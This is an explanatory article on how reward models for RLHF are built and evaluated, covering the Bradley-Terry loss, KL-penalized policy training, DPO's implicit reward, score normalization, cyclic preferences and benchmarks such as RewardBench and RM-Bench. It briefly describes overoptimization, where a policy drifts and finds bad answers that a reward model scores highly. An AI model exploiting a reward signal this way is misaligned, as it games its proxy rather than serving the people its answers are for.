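# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they are built and how they are evaluated

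## What a reward model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it collects more of some numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but no formula measures how well a paragraph explains opportunity cost. In RLHF, people instead compare answers two at a time, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, on those comparisons. The reward model then scores new answers in place of people, because training requires far more scores than people could supply by hand.

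RLHF assumes that people's comparisons reflect a reward function that nobody can observe. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this function the ground-truth reward. It encodes at least some of what people prefer, and developers ultimately want to raise its average value. The reward model is a proxy for it. Experimenters who need to measure the ground-truth reward often simulate it with a second, stronger reward model. In practice, the preferences are those of whoever made the comparisons, who may be a few dozen contractors working from written instructions.

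### The process in order

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT as canonical. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the details of the recipe.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. A base language model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. About 40 contractors for OpenAI wrote example answers, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution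 over answers to a prompt.

Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Most of the answers came from the supervised policy. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. These labels are noisy, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

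The developers then train the reward model on these pairs. Ouyang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and changed its last layer to output a single number for a prompt and answer. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. They found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, because the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element prevented the overfitting.

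In the last stage, developers train the policy against the reward model. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

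### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair says which answer won but gives no score to either. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of choosing one item over another is its share of their combined strength. For answers A and B with strengths a and b:

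P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

A neural network can put out any number, negative ones included, so reward modeling writes each strength as the exponential of a score r:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression in the difference of the scores alone:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

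Training picks the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. In practice that means minimizing, over all pairs, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the labeler chose A, and about 1.70 if the labeler chose B, which had only an 18% chance. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has the same size as the probability given to the answer the labeler did not choose. This is 0.18 if the labeler chose A and 0.82 if the labeler chose B, so the loss pushes on the scores more than four times as hard when the labeler chose B.

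The gap between two answers' scores therefore reflects how much labelers agree on which is better. If three in four labelers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log 3, about 1.1, and a wider gap would fit worse. But the model describes people imperfectly. It implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, while real labelers misclick and misread at some constant rate. It also puts every answer on a single scale, so it can't represent two groups of labelers who want different things. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, which seems fair.

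### What the policy maximizes

With a reward model in hand, the aim of the final stage fits on one line. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the frozen starting policy, x for a prompt and y for an answer:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over the training prompts and the policy's own answers. The first term increases with the answers' scores. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point. For a single answer, the penalty is β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. If an answer has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, its penalty is 3.0β, or 0.3 points of reward when β is 0.1.

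*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more reliable. When the policy moves far from those answers, it can find bad ones that score well, a failure called overoptimization. Razin and colleagues add that the penalty helps preserve abilities from earlier training.

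The constant β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If answers A and B from the worked pair were equally likely at the start, the best policy favors A by about 4.5 to 1 when β is 1 and by about 20 to 1 when β is 0.5. No real training run reaches the exact solution, but the formula shows that a modest difference in score can change the policy greatly when the penalty is weak.

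InstructGPT's objective also had a term that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, and it greatly reduced that harm.

### Three ways to use the scores

In policy-gradient training, the use described so far, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The update then makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. The advantage is the score minus the expected score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets the expected score from a value model, another network that predicts at each token the reward still to come. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. If ρ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under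 the weights that generated the answer, PPO maximizes the smaller of ρ × advantage and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as probable, its gradient is zero, so that batch stops raising its probability.

Two common variants drop the value model and compare several answers to the same prompt instead. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score, so the best answer has an advantage of 2.0 − 0.67, or about 1.33. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, here 1.0, and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.61, which gives the best answer an advantage of about 1.6. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually puts the KL penalty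 directly into the loss. All three algorithms are on-policy, or nearly so, which means they learn from answers that the policy has just written. The reward model must therefore score text that no labeler has seen, from a policy that changes during training.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but it requires generating and scoring N answers for every reply. Only the order of the scores matters, whereas in policy-gradient training the distances between scores also affect the update. Razin and colleagues note that best-of-N applies the reward model to users' prompts, while policy-gradient training applies it to a fixed training set. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling.

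Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution above in reverse. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

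loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β · log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

which a developer can minimize directly by adjusting the policy. In its basic form DPO works off-policy, from a fixed set of pairs whose answers may come from other models. A reward model comes back in when developers want fresh pairs. The current policy writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and a high and a low scorer become the chosen and the rejected answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, count such online versions of direct alignment, the family to which DPO belongs, among the established uses of reward models.

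### Origins, 2017 to 2022

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used to train chatbots. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, typically within 3 to 5 seconds. A reward model fitted to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula supplied the reward, while the policy kept training and produced new clips to compare. The paper compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To allow for labelers' mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the choices were random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated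 robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward for that behavior by hand.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from length, because the models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised training.

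InstructGPT extended the approach to a wide range of instructions. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not just learned the quirks of the first group. Later in 2022, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

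### Where learned reward models remain in use

Since late 2024, programs have replaced reward models for much of the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs generated code against unit tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. According to Lambert, most such setups have no learned reward model, because training against a checker is far less prone to overoptimization. For the same reason, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have removed the KL penalty, so the policy can move freely away from its starting point.

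Checks of this kind need an answer that a program can verify. The explanation of opportunity cost has no such answer, so developers still use a learned reward model for prompts like it. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, was trained with both kinds of reward. Its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, then used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general queries. The final round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards for reasoning with preference reward models for everything else.

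Training recipes from 2026 divide the work further. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, developers train separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match them all. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. In principle, each specialist can have its own source of reward, such as a checker for mathematics or a learned reward model for conversation.

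Malik and colleagues list uses for reward models outside reinforcement learning, including filtering training data and choosing among a model's answers at inference time. The second use is simple, but Lambert found that choosing among parallel answers with a trained scorer had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models as of 2026. Anthropic did mention the technique when it announced Claude 4.

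Researchers still disagree about how much a learned reward model adds over plain DPO. Malik and colleagues noted in 2025 that the simpler direct methods reportedly work better in many cases. Lambert, a coauthor of that paper, writes in the November 2026 version of his textbook that reinforcement learning still wins out despite its greater complexity, though he concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify. Some of that success comes from tasks with verifiable answers, which don't involve a learned reward model, so it is weak evidence of which method is better for open-ended prompts.

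## The standard design: a language model with a single-score output

Most reward models are language models with one part replaced. A language model is usually a transformer, a neural network that turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. An output layer then converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers keep the transformer and replace the output layer with a much smaller layer, called the scalar head, that returns one number.

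### From hidden state to score

The reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one text, which ends with a special token that marks the end of the answer. The head uses only the hidden state at that final token. A transformer that reads from left to right computes each hidden state from the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole answer. The head multiplies each number in this hidden state, h, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

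r(x, y) = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d

In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096, so the head adds about four thousand weights to a network of eight billion.

The head starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts from a trained language model because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains, a reward model needs to understand language. Training then usually adjusts the whole network, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models have also performed competitively with the transformer frozen.

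The head can produce a number at every token, but only the one at the end-of-text marker is a score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's work on summaries, prints the outputs for one summary. They begin at −4.87, reach 0.24 at the closing question mark and end at 0.65 on the end marker. The loss applies only to the end marker, so the earlier outputs have no training target, and in that study they were almost always negative. If a summary reaches the length limit before its end marker, the number at its last token isn't a valid score, and the PPO code doesn't use it.

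### What the loss leaves undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores a constant added to every score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same one. If C(x) is the constant for prompt x, then

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Suppose two explanations of opportunity cost score 2.0 and 0.5, and two recipes for lentil soup score −3.0 and −4.0. A reward model that gave the recipes 7.0 and 6.0 instead would have the same loss. The scores therefore can't show whether the recipes are better or worse answers than the explanations.

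The overall level of the scores varies between training runs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports results for 2.8-billion-parameter reward models trained with four random seeds. Across the seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4, which is more than the typical spread of scores within one model. Accuracy on validation pairs had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

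The offset C(x) doesn't affect many uses of a reward model, because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to a single prompt. RLOO and GRPO subtract an average over answers to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, C(x) multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. PPO's value model has to learn the offset, which gives it more to predict but doesn't change which policy is best.

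Comparing scores across prompts causes problems, for instance when someone keeps every answer in a dataset that scores above 1.0. Combining several reward models can also cause problems. If one model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5 and another scores them 11.0 and 12.0, taking the minimum ignores the second model, because the first model's score is always lower. The median has a similar problem. With an average, a constant offset in one model's scores shifts the results for both answers by the same amount.

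### Normalization and the squared-score penalty

The simplest correction is to shift all the scores equally by adding a constant to the head's output, as with InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues did the same, using their reference summaries to set the constant. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also fixed the scale, so that scores for the starting policy's answers had mean 0 and variance 1. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty, so a fixed scale makes it easier to reuse a value of β. But a single shift does not remove the differences between prompts.

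Eisenstein and colleagues addressed those differences by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η · [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]²

where η is a small positive number. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 add up to 2.5, so their penalty is 6.25η. Scores of 0.75 and −0.75 have the same difference and no penalty. Training therefore pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero, which settles C(x) for each prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists the penalty as an option that is off by default, with 0.01 as an example value for η.

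Even with the penalty, a score of zero only means "about as good as the answers collected for this prompt." If every soup recipe in the data was bad, the best of them would still score above zero. Comparing answers to different prompts would show whether one prompt's answers are better than another's. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt and argue that cross-prompt pairs can train better reward models. But the labeler's task becomes stranger, because it isn't obvious how to compare a soup recipe with an explanation of opportunity cost. Labels for single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic," avoid the problem because they don't depend on a comparison.

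### Starting model, data and number of epochs

The head is tiny, so most of a reward model's ability comes from the transformer beneath it and the preference data. To measure how much each matters, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of the standard design and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the one correct answer out of four. One of their datasets, the Tulu mix, has about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. The other, the Skywork mix, has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the average score of the best reward model for each combination of starting model and data.

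| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
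| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Training on the Skywork and Tulu data together beat training on either alone for every starting model that allows the comparison. The two datasets improved different skills. When training started from the fine-tuned Tulu 8B model, Skywork data led to a score of 93.7% on recognizing answers that stay on topic, compared with 71.3% for Tulu data. Tulu data did better on factual accuracy, with 74.3% compared with 62.9%.

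The starting model mattered at least as much. With both datasets, a reward model built on the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one built on the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, scored 72.8. That 7.9-point gain is more than twice the gain from moving from the 8B to the 70B Instruct model. The starting model's particular skills also carried over to the reward model. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6% on the math questions, compared with 69.9% for the 70B Llama. The reward models also ranked text from their own starting model's family slightly higher than other reward models did.

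The usual advice is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting. Lambert still describes this as the most common practice. But eight of the eighteen models in the table were trained for two epochs. Each of the eighteen was the best model from a search over epochs, learning rates and seeds, so the count doesn't prove that two epochs are better on average, but it does suggest that the number of epochs is worth testing. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also used two epochs, on about 70,000 pairs.

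The old advice may partly reflect the data used at the time, such as the overlapping pairs behind InstructGPT's reward model. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a reward model trained on the shuffled pairs processes it eight times in a single epoch. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, each answer appears only once per epoch.

### What one number can express

A reward model can give two equally good answers the same score, in which case the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But if labelers must pick a winner, even between "red" and "green" as a color of the rainbow, the loss pushes the scores apart. Repeated labels for the same pair would balance out these arbitrary choices, but most pairs have only one label.

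Malik and colleagues included questions with several right answers in the Ties section of RewardBench 2. A reward model does well on this section if it scores all the right answers above the wrong ones without large gaps among the right ones. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on Tulu data, 56.0 on Skywork data and 87.6 on both, so a scalar head can handle ties fairly well after suitable training. When a reward model does leave large gaps among right answers, the policy's answers become less varied. If "red" outscores "green" by 1.0, the two were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the optimal policy answers "red" about 22,000 times as often as "green".

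A single score per answer can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the first two preferences require A to score above C, and the third requires C to score above A, so the scores can match at most two of the three. A cycle can appear even when every labeler is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank the answers from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, while the actual split is 67% to 33%.

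One remedy is a model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner. This can represent cycles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and the prediction can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a general preference model that avoids both problems. Its head gives each answer a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, (a, b), and the preference for answer 1 over answer 2 is

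s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

with σ(s) as the probability that answer 1 wins. Swapping the answers flips the sign of s, so their order in the input doesn't matter. If b is 1 for every answer, s becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model again. If the vectors for A, B and C instead have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, s is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Each answer then beats the next with a probability of about 70%. With enough dimensions, vectors of this kind can reproduce any consistent table of pairwise preferences, and each answer still needs only one pass through the network.

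Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in every set. Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly, below the two-thirds ceiling for a perfect cycle. These results confirm that the general preference model's vectors can represent cycles, but they don't show how common cycles are in real preference data.

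The other evidence is mixed. On the original RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. That benchmark scores separate pairs with one correct answer each, so the gains probably don't come from representing cycles. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with its own. Policies trained with the general preference model won more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all twelve comparisons. But they tended to write longer answers, and when the results were corrected for length, they did worse in ten of the twelve. A follow-up, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), separates preferences into a part that a ranking can represent and a cyclic part.

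A single score can't distinguish labelers who disagree with each other from labelers who are each unsure. Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every labeler found the choice difficult and picked the short answer six times in ten, so training treats both cases the same way. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer about 58 times as often as the detailed one, and the 40% who prefer detail almost always get an answer they don't want.

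Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every answer has one true value and that each labeler sees that value plus a personal bias. The formula follows if the differences in bias are independent draws from a single bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. This treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, but two camps with stable, opposite tastes would produce a distribution with two peaks. The general preference model doesn't solve this problem, because it too predicts one probability for the whole population. A reward model needs information about who is asking, or at least separate scores for qualities such as brevity and detail that can be weighted differently for different people.

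### Is the right order enough?

Another objection to Bradley-Terry is that reward modeling provides too few comparisons per answer. Statisticians developed the model for settings like tournaments, where each player appears many times. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from competing language models, is similar. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models with over 26,000 comparisons each on average. In reward modeling, an answer may appear in just one comparison, far too few to estimate its score separately. But a reward model learns one function from hidden states to scores, and every comparison helps to fit that function. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as data grow, provided that a single, sufficiently smooth true reward exists.

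They also argue that the probabilities aren't needed. To find the best answer, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any training method that achieves this will do. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that learns to tell chosen answers from rejected ones without looking at them in pairs, and its output serves as the score. It worked well in more than 12,000 training runs covering six base models and two datasets.

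The argument holds for best-of-N sampling but not for policy-gradient training, where the distances between scores matter too. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them 1.0, 0.1 and 0. The order is the same, but the middle answer's GRPO advantage is +0.59 under the first model and −0.59 under the second, so the update makes that answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF depends on the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy.

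The score gaps from a Bradley-Terry model aren't fully reliable either. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that larger gaps went with higher accuracy, but the probabilities predicted from them didn't match how often the reward models were right. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives developers only approximate gaps, although they need good ones to train a policy.

### DPO's implicit reward: a design without a head

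A reward model can also work without a separate scoring head. DPO's loss treats β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] as the reward for an answer, so a policy trained this way can score answers if developers keep π₀, the model it started from. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this reward adds up how much more or less likely training has made each token. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses these scores to build new preference pairs for further rounds of DPO. Developers who have already run DPO get this reward model without more training, but scoring an answer takes a pass through both networks.

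The implicit reward often ranks answers less accurately than a scalar head, although in principle it can express everything a scalar head can. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* compared the two designs on the same summaries in the same order, and the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) suggests that this is because the implicit reward depends on how well the underlying model generates text.

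Razin and colleagues tested one version of that idea, that an implicit reward model does worse because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They found that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. Their puzzle was to find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start, which is much harder than checking a given route. The implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the 98.0% for a model with a scalar head, but it couldn't produce any valid routes.

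Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. With a scalar head, a training step raises the scores of answers whose hidden states resemble the chosen answer's, which usually includes paraphrases. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer's particular tokens, which lowers the probability of other tokens that could have appeared in the same place. Training on "I agree" can therefore lower the reward for "Yes, that's right."

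To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both designs to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed its ranking of the paraphrases. The test used only eight handwritten answers and small models, which makes it an extreme case. In a more realistic comparison, they trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The scalar head was generally more accurate on test answers that were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well or better.

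## Accuracy on preference data

Comparisons between reward models, like the one between scalar heads and DPO's implicit reward, usually rest on accuracy. Testers take preference pairs that the reward model has not trained on, score both answers in each pair, and count how often the chosen answer scores higher:

accuracy = (pairs where r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all pairs)

Accuracy is quick to measure. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training a policy against every candidate would take far longer, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy. However, the more accurate of two reward models doesn't always lead to the better policy.

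### How the test format changes the number

The simplest test item is a pair of answers, where guessing scores 50%. Most RewardBench 2 items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer first about 73% of the time (0.9³). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons share the right answer's score. (With random scores, independence would predict 12.5%, but the actual figure is 25%.) A score in the seventies on a four-answer test can therefore reflect the same ability as 90% on pairs.

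Evaluators must also decide how to score ties. A scalar head almost never gives two answers the same score, but a language model that rates answers from 1 to 10 often does. Suppose it gives the right answer an 8 and the wrong answers 8, 6 and 5. Malik and colleagues award half a point, which is what breaking the tie at random would earn on average. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts the item as wrong. Some judges also fail to give a usable rating. Selene-1-Mini, a language model fine-tuned for judging, produced invalid output on 71% of that benchmark's four-answer items when it rated answers one at a time, so its score of 25.6% mostly reflects formatting.

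The source of the answers also matters. On-policy answers all come from one policy and may differ only slightly, while a fixed benchmark has to use answers that other models wrote earlier, some of which are easy to tell apart. Other benchmark answers contain planted errors. When Malik and colleagues built their factual questions, they compared language models' natural mistakes with mistakes they had told the models to insert. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes, so a benchmark full of planted errors can overstate how well a reward model will do in training.

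### What each benchmark isolates

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. Ai2 filtered 5,123 candidate prompts down to 2,985, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). In many pairs, the answers differ in a small but checkable way, such as a bug in one of two programs. Others are easier, such as a subset of the chat pairs that compares a strong model's answers with a weak model's. Three of the top five models in Ai2's announcement were trained with DPO, so implicit rewards did well at the start.

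RM-Bench, also from 2024, separates content from style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a test of two weaknesses, missing subtle differences in content and favoring polished style. It covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. In its easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, with more detail or formatting. In the normal ones both answers have the same style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that looked only at style would score 100%, 50% and 0%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for many reward models, including these:

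| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The first model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style often outweighed correctness in its scores. The best model scores only about four points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the series' results to its data, 40 million preference pairs that people and language-model judges curated together. But the starting model matters too, since the Qwen and Llama versions of about the same size differ by 16 points on the hard pairs.

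Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, designed the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to avoid both planted errors and labels from language models. It has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 chatbots, and its accuracy score excludes ties. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers, all from the same language model, much as in best-of-N sampling. They discarded most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, partly because a model can reason nonsensically and still guess the correct letter on a multiple-choice question. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong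 answer.

The two parts can rank reward models very differently. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched only 59.1% of human votes, which put it near the bottom of 29 systems, but it scored 64% on the correctness pairs, second among the trained reward models.

Voters choose the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one, and they often prefer long answers. A baseline that always picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes and outperformed five of the trained reward models. On the pairs where the shorter answer won, the baseline's accuracy dropped to 6.1%, and the best judge's accuracy dropped from 68.6% to 55.3%. On the correctness pairs, the baseline scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

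RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The table shows how right answers differ from wrong ones in each domain. It also gives scores for the top reward model in Malik and colleagues' ranking and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
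|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or helps as the guidelines require | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
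| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

In the instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a well-written answer that broke the prompt's rule might be compared with a poor answer that obeyed it, and it wouldn't be clear which should score higher.

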